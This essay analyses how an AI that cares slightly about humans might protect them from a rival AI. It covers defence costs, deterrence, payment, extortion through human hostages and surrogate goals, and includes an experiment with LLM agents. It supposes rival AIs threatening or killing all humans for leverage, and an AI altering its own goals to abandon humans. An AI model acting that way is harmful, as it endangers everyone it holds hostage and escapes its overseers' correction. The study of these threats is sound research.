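Human bodies are harder to protect than computers, partly because nobody can restore a person from a backup. People also share the same basic biology, so one disease can threaten almost everyone, and an AI that cares about them can't redesign them to differ from one another. They have to breathe, drink and eat, so they can never cut themselves off completely from their surroundings.

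Protection that targets one disease also takes time. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines that December. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to administer them. AI could shorten the research and perhaps the trials, but someone would still have to deliver each dose, and the body would still need days or weeks to respond to it.

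Broad defences avoid some of this delay because they work without anyone knowing which disease is coming. Filters clean the air in buildings, respirators clean the air their wearers breathe, and routine testing can reveal an outbreak early. These defences also protect against natural diseases, so people might pay for many of them even if no AI system were a threat.

The equipment looks affordable on a rough calculation. If reusable respirators cost $30 each, giving one to each of eight billion people would cost $240 billion, about 9 percent of the world's annual military spending. If the respirators lasted ten years, they would cost $24 billion a year, or about 0.02 percent of the world's economic output. Filters, spare parts and distribution would raise the cost, perhaps several times over.

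A caring AI with a budget of one millionth of the world's output, about $110 million today, could not afford even the respirators until the economy had doubled about eight times. As growth continued, the respirators would take up a shrinking share of the budget, because their cost depends on the number of people and not on the size of the rival's industry. A good respirator would not become less effective if more attackers had more of the same pathogen.

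A respirator works only while someone is wearing it, though. People take them off to eat, and few would wear one for years in case of an attack that might never come. A rival could wait until people became less careful. It might also find a pathogen that spreads by a route the defences don't cover. A caring AI could respond by moving people into sealed shelters, which would take much more energy. Nobody knows how well any of these measures would work against an AI system that was far better at biology than human scientists.

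### Where protection is cheap

Whether a caring AI could protect humans with few resources depends on which of these dangers it faced:

| Danger | Likely cost of defence | What the cost mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fast projectiles from far away | Low for each one if the AI has power in space, high for thousands at once | The rival's energy and the amount of warning |
| Lasers in the solar system | Unknown, because the AI has to stop the device itself | How many places it has to watch, and how easily it can strike |
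| Ballistic missiles | High | The number of missiles launched together |
| Attacks on software | Unknown, but possibly low | The number of flaws and how fast repairs spread |
| Pathogens | Low for basic equipment, unknown for reliable safety | The number of people and the rival's skill in biology |

Defending against missiles and projectiles costs more as the rival's industry grows. The cost of repairing software and filtering air depends more on how much there is to protect, so a growing AI economy could eventually afford these defences easily. But a rival skilled enough to get around them could make them useless without expanding its industry.

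A caring AI would need to protect humans against every danger its rival could realistically pose, and the defence that took the most resources would account for most of the total. If air filters and software repairs each took a billionth of the AI's resources and missile defence took a thousandth, the total would be about a thousandth, or 1,000 times a budget of one millionth. The AI could reduce that total by threatening to retaliate against missile attacks, as the United States does with Russia and China, instead of trying to intercept every missile.

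## Whether an AI that cares only slightly would fight, pay or give in

When the United States threatens to retaliate against Russia or China, it is protecting its own people. An AI that cares only slightly about humans would be making the same kind of threat to protect others, and it might lose very little by letting them die. A rival that knew this could doubt the threat and attack anyway. The AI might do better to pay the rival to stay away from Earth, but that could teach rivals to use humans as hostages.

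### Threatening a war over Earth

Suppose an AI would give up at most one millionth of all resources to save humans. It warns a rival that taking Earth will start a war, in which each side would lose 1 percent of all resources. If the rival attacks anyway, the caring AI would let Earth go, because it would lose 10,000 times as much by fighting as it is willing to give up for humans. Even if war was certain to save them, an AI would fight only if it would give up at least 1 percent of all resources for them. If the chance of saving them was one half, it would have to be willing to give up at least 2 percent.

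The rival doesn't need to be sure of a war to stay away, though. It compares its gain with the loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it, a rule that the encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* also gives. If the rival is certain to succeed and gains only Earth's share of sunlight, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, then a 1 in 22 million chance of losing 1 percent is enough to deter it. The caring AI values humans very little, but still about 2,200 times as much as the rival values Earth's sunlight, so it would accept up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1 percent. That is an expected loss of a millionth, which is its whole budget. The caring AI would therefore run a wide range of risks that would deter the rival.

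The source of the risk is harder to see. An AI that always acted on its calculations would never fight this war, and a rival that understood it well would know that. The risk could come from fighting near Earth that spreads by mistake, or from a commitment made in advance. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, thinks such systems may be able to make credible commitments, for example by deploying subordinate systems with instructions that others can inspect. A caring AI could put such a subordinate in charge of some weapons and order it to start a war with a probability of 1 in 20,000 if Earth went dark.

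### A threat no larger than the theft

A smaller threat would also be enough. French nuclear strategy rested on a similar comparison, which Hyland (1985), in *French Nuclear Forces*, calls proportional deterrence. A weak state can deter a strong one if it can do more damage than conquering it would be worth, so the strategy did not depend on France being able to defeat the Soviet Union, which it could not have done. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, credits the strategist Pierre Gallois with the theory of deterrence "of the strong by the weak", which gave intellectual legitimacy to a small, independent nuclear force.

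To deter a rival from taking Earth's sunlight, the caring AI would have to threaten damage exceeding 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the share Earth receives. It could threaten to wreck solar collectors that gather that much light. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, where sunlight is nearly seven times stronger, these would cover about 19 million square kilometres, slightly more than Russia. The AI could use up 2,200 units of its own resources for each unit it destroyed and still stay within a budget of one millionth of the Sun's output. It might have to wreck the collectors more than once, because the rival might rebuild them in a week but would keep Earth's sunlight for good.

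A proportional threat also suits small thefts. If a rival put up a shade that blocked 1 percent of Earth's sunlight, the planet would eventually cool by about 0.6°C, not counting climate feedbacks. Nobody would believe a threat of all-out war over that, but the caring AI could threaten to destroy the shade, or collectors of the same size belonging to the rival.

Unlike a caring AI, France would have been retaliating for its own destruction. If a rival killed everyone on Earth in an hour, a caring AI that retaliated afterwards would use up resources without saving anyone. In a slow attack, it would have a reason to strike back while there were still people to save. To have a reason to retaliate after a fast attack, it would need a commitment to do so, or a reputation it wanted to keep for other purposes.

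Retaliation might also start a war that would use more resources than the caring AI is willing to commit. If wrecking the collectors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a war that used up 1 percent of the AI's resources, the expected loss would be ten times a budget of one millionth of those resources. The risk of war could depend on the target. France moved from threatening cities to threatening centres of power, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *French nuclear deterrence and Europe*. An AI system might accept the loss of some distant collectors as a penalty but treat an attack on its main computers as the start of a war.

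### West Berlin and other protected places

In the early 1960s, West Berlin was a city of about two million people, some 170 kilometres inside East Germany. It had a garrison of roughly 12,000 American, British and French soldiers, and the Soviet Union had around 20 divisions in the surrounding country. The garrison couldn't have held the city for long. It was there as a tripwire, so that an attack on the city would set off a much larger war, perhaps a nuclear one.

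The Soviet Union never invaded West Berlin, which fits the idea that a small chance of an enormous loss can protect something of limited value to the attacker. But nobody can say how close Soviet leaders came to invading, and Western governments had reasons to fight beyond the city itself, since giving it up would have made their promise to defend the rest of Western Europe look weaker. A caring AI might have a similar reason to stand by humans, but only if it had other promises to keep, such as a promise to protect other AI systems.

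The Soviet Union also applied pressure without invading. In June 1948 it closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, and Western aircraft then carried in about 2.3 million tons of coal, food and other supplies. The Berliners needed no more than before, but supplying them by air took far more resources. A rival AI could similarly increase the resources needed to sustain humans by shading or heating the planet until people could live only in shelters.

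West Berlin is a single case, but *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984) covers 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third tried to protect the target. It leaves out cases in which the protector had made no open threat beforehand, such as South Korea in 1950. Protection succeeded more often when the protector had close economic and political ties to the target, and when the local military balance favoured the protector. Huth and Russett found no systematic link between success and a formal alliance, nuclear weapons, the overall strategic balance or how firm the protector had been in earlier crises.

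These findings are discouraging for a caring AI that hopes to protect humans with a large force elsewhere in the solar system, because only local forces mattered in the study. Humans might also have little to trade with the AI protecting them. When protection failed, the protector's willingness to go to war was linked only to an alliance and to the threatened state's military value, and humans might have very little military value.

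Later studies disagree about some of this. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, find that alliances and nuclear weapons do affect both sides' decisions, and that the balance of forces matters too. Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, found in 58 cases that protection worked better when the protector could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. Local forces strong enough to do that would be a form of denial, so the caring AI could not entirely avoid the cost of denial by making threats.

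Researchers disagree about how often such threats succeed. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) describes one dispute, in which Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of those cases as real attempts at deterrence, and at most two of the ten as successes.

Fearon's explanation is that a crisis begins only if the challenger chooses to start one. Challengers that expect strong resistance and don't want the territory much don't start one, so they never appear in the data. Those that start a crisis anyway must want the territory badly, so even a believable threat often fails against them. A caring AI could therefore deter a dozen rivals without knowing it, then fail to deter one that does start a crisis, probably because that rival wants something more than sunlight.

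### Paying the rival to stay away

Both sides can gain from a peaceful division because fighting wastes resources, as in Salib and Goldstein's example of a war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* builds on James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model, which also covers sides of unequal strength. If war would destroy a fifth of the disputed resources and one side has a 30 percent chance of winning, that side can expect 24 percent of the original total from fighting and the other side 56 percent. Any split that gives the weaker side between 24 and 44 percent is better for both than war.

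A deal over Earth could leave far more room for agreement. A rival that could take the planet without losses or risk should accept anything above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of resources to leave it alone. If the attack would use up 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the rival should accept anything above 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A caring AI with a budget of one millionth would give up thousands of times more than either amount. It could hand over the same Russia-sized patch of collectors that it might otherwise have threatened to wreck.

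The price would then depend on how well each side bargained. If they split the difference, the caring AI would pay about half a millionth, or 1,100 times what the sunlight was worth to its rival. The protection cost would depend mostly on how much the caring AI cared, provided the rival could find that out, rather than on the value of Earth or the strength of the rival.

### Why a deal might not hold

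The two sides may disagree about who would win. In the example above, suppose one side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 70 percent chance. The first then expects fighting to be worth 64 percent of the pot and the second expects 56 percent, so no split can give both what they expect. Goldstein expects AI systems and humans to disagree about their chances because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two have never fought, and both have a reason to bluff. Two AI systems might reason more alike than an AI and a human, but they too would have no previous wars to learn from.

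Not knowing what a rival would accept is a smaller problem in a dispute over Earth than in most others, because a caring AI could offer ten times the value of the sunlight Earth receives and use less than half a percent of its budget.

Changes in power are more dangerous, because they can cause a war even when both sides know everything. Take two AI systems that will produce one unit of resources a year between them for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of the remaining output and give the winner the rest. The older system has a 60 percent chance of winning today, but only a 20 percent chance next year because the newer one is improving quickly. If the older system fights now, it can expect 4.8 units. Both would prefer an even split for ten years, which would give them 5 units each. But from next year the newer system could expect 64 percent of the remaining output by fighting, so it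 would have no reason to leave the older one more than 36 percent. Even if the newer system gave up all of the first year's output, the older one would end up with only 4.24 units, so it attacks now.

Goldstein's examples of wars and attacks with this motive include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. He thinks sudden jumps in ability make AI systems especially prone to such wars. Humans could die in one even if neither side wanted anything from Earth.

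Handing over resources would sometimes change the balance of power. Goldstein mentions the Golan Heights, high ground that gives its owner such an advantage that compromise is very difficult. Once a Dyson swarm existed, giving up as much sunlight as Earth receives would be too small a loss to affect the balance. Handing over factories while most industry was still on Earth would affect it much more.

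No court would make the rival keep its promise, so the caring AI could send it the energy from some collectors each day and stop as soon as it moved towards Earth. The rival would then do better to leave Earth alone as long as each day's energy was worth more than a day of Earth's sunlight. The rival could still ask for more. According to the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, the English paid Viking armies 10,000 pounds of silver to go away in 991, 16,000 in 994 and 48,000 in 1012, although historians doubt that the figures are accurate. If a rival started by demanding the value of Earth's sunlight and doubled its demand each time, the twelfth doubling would take it past a budget of one millionth.

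Other rivals could also ask to be paid. A strong enough defence works against any number of rivals that act separately, but a payment satisfies only the one that receives it. At 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ each, the budget would run out after about 2,200 rivals. The number of rivals could exceed that, because AI systems can copy themselves and a rival could set up new systems just to collect payments.

If a war started, the two sides might still agree to keep humans out of it. Goldstein treats this as another stag hunt. With his numbers, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Armies have held back by using obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or a ban on a type of weapon. Goldstein worries that AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own to spare in return. But Earth has a very clear boundary, which two AI systems could recognise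 without much discussion.

### Demands made through humans

A rival that doesn't want Earth could still profit from threatening it. It could threaten to kill everyone unless the caring AI hands over some collectors. The most it could get is what the caring AI would give up for humans, minus the resources needed to sustain them, since handing over more would leave the caring AI worse off than letting them die. An AI that would give up a tenth of its resources for humans could therefore lose almost a tenth to extortion, while one that would give up a millionth could lose at most a millionth.

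Christiano lists this kind of bargaining as a possible exception to his strategy-stealing argument. In his example, 99 percent of agents have one set of values and 1 percent have another. The small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the large group can't copy the threat because it has too much to lose. He says he has no strong view about how serious the problem is.

Extortion could be worse for humans than an ordinary attack. Redwood Research writes that an AI system might harm people to carry out a threat, either its own or one that somebody else had paid it to execute, and that the result would probably be worse than death. Redwood considers such motives unlikely.

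Caring only slightly about humans gives an AI some protection from extortion, because it wouldn't give up much to save them. A rival that could get at most a millionth of the AI's resources might not bother to threaten them, especially if the AI could retaliate. Threats that demand something may also be less likely to work than threats that tell someone to stay away. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* describes this as a widely held belief among researchers, and cites Thomas Schelling's suggestion that demands are less believable because the side making them has to act first.

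A caring AI would need to know whether the rival would attack Earth even if it expected no payment. A rival that wants the sunlight will take it if nobody pays, so refusing to pay leaves humans in danger. A rival that only wants a ransom gains nothing from killing people after the caring AI has refused, except a reputation for carrying out its threats. The two can look alike, because a rival that only wants a ransom has a reason to pretend it wants the sunlight.

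An AI could also stop caring about humans to avoid being blackmailed. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an advanced AI system might change its own goals to bargain better or resist blackmail. If it stopped caring about humans, the result would be a disaster for them because they would be left unprotected. An AI that judged the change by its present goals would therefore have a reason not to make it, but the reason would be weak if the AI cared only slightly about humans.

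### Whether refusing works

The caring AI could announce that it will never pay a ransom. If rivals believe this before they make any threats, they have little reason to make them. But a rival might commit itself too. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource, before either can check what the other has done. Neither can then back down. Similarly, a caring AI might commit itself never to pay just as its rival commits itself to killing everyone unless it is paid.

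Governments have faced a milder form of this choice with kidnappers. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimate that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 percent more between 1978 and 2013.

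RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, which covers 45 years of kidnappings, is more sceptical. It says that earlier research found little evidence that refusing to pay deters kidnappers, and that more recent work also casts doubt on the policy, except for one study that found paying would have led to more kidnappings. Both findings could be true, because paying may attract more kidnappers while refusing may fail to stop those who want publicity or who take whichever foreigners they can reach.

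Neither result applies easily to a threat against everyone on a planet. A government that refuses to pay may lose a hostage, but its other citizens could be safer for years afterwards. But a rival AI could hold all living humans hostage at once. If the caring AI refused and the rival killed everyone, nobody would be left to benefit from the caring AI's reputation for refusing. A rival that threatened one city at a time would be more like the kidnappers, and refusing might then save more people than it lost, though some would die first.

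### Giving rivals something else to threaten

Some researchers have looked for ways to make failed threats harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published it the following year under the name *surrogate goals*. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines a woman who decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres wide. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still hand over her money, but if she refuses, the threatener makes the sphere instead of killing her.

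A caring AI could similarly adopt a new goal that rivals could threaten in place of humans. As Baumann acknowledges, this would not reduce the AI's losses to extortion, because it would have to give in to the new threats as readily as to the old ones. But it would protect people if the AI didn't pay and the rival carried out its threat.

Surrogate goals are hard to implement because rivals have to believe that the new goal is real, and it must be about as attractive to threaten as the old one. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the two sides may not know enough about each other to judge this. Another difficulty arises if several AI systems care about humans. In the earlier essay, Baumann considers a family whose members each choose a different surrogate goal. A threat against one of these goals puts pressure on one person, while a death threat puts pressure on all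 of them. A rival might likewise prefer to threaten humans, because that would put pressure on every AI that cares about them.

It also helps only against extortion. A rival that wanted Earth's sunlight would get nothing from making platinum spheres.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give agents based on language models a surrogate goal, meant to make them as likely to give in to a substitute threat as to the original one. In one of their 101 invented scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

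Two methods worked much better than simply instructing the model to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones. One was to train the model further on examples. The other split the task into three separate requests. The model first checked whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because the model might be less likely to give in if its input showed that the threat was harmless. Both methods matched the target behaviour about equally well, and the three-step method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

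These results come from models released in 2023 and early 2024, which only had to choose between giving in and refusing. Before the researchers adjusted the instructions, some models gave in to pointless threats almost as often as to real ones. The experiment tested only the side receiving the threats. Nobody has tested whether a hostile AI system would switch to threatening the surrogate goal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also suggests that AI systems could simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting. Both sides would be better off than if they had fought, and humans wouldn't be caught in the fighting. But if the rival won the simulation, it would get whatever was in dispute, which might be Earth. The Center thinks that advanced AI systems will probably adopt arrangements like these by default, but that a hasty early commitment could rule them out.

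### How much an AI would have to care

The table assumes that a Dyson swarm exists, that each side would lose 1 percent of all resources in a war, and that paying or fighting would certainly save humans. The fourth column assumes the rival would also gain a strategic advantage worth 1 percent by taking Earth.

| Most the AI would give up for humans | Would it fight a war for them? | Could it outbid a rival that wants sunlight? | Could it outbid a rival that wants a strategic advantage? | Most that extortion could take, compared with Earth's sunlight |
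|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-billionth | No | No | No | About a fifth |
| One millionth | No, but it would risk a 1 in 10,000 chance of one | Yes | No | 2,200 times |
| One thousandth | No, but it would risk a 1 in 10 chance of one | Yes | No | 2.2 million times |
| One tenth | Yes | Yes | Yes | 220 million times |

An AI that would give up less than half a billionth of its resources for humans can't match what Earth's sunlight is worth to a rival. Above that level, it can protect humans from a rival that wants only sunlight, either through payment, if the rival keeps its side of the deal, or through proportional retaliation, if the retaliation doesn't spread. At about 1 percent, the AI's threat of all-out war becomes believable, and it could also pay off a rival with strategic aims. Giving in to extortion can save humans whenever the AI would give up more than the cost of sustaining them,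 but only if the rival is satisfied with what the AI is willing to lose. An AI that cares a great deal is better able to fight or pay, but it is also a much more profitable target.

All these levels would be higher before the swarm was finished. When collectors in space gathered a thousand times as much light as Earth receives, Earth's sunlight would be worth about a thousandth of the total. At that point, an AI with a budget of one millionth could not buy off a rival, and it could retaliate in proportion within that budget only if each unit it used destroyed about a thousand of the rival's.
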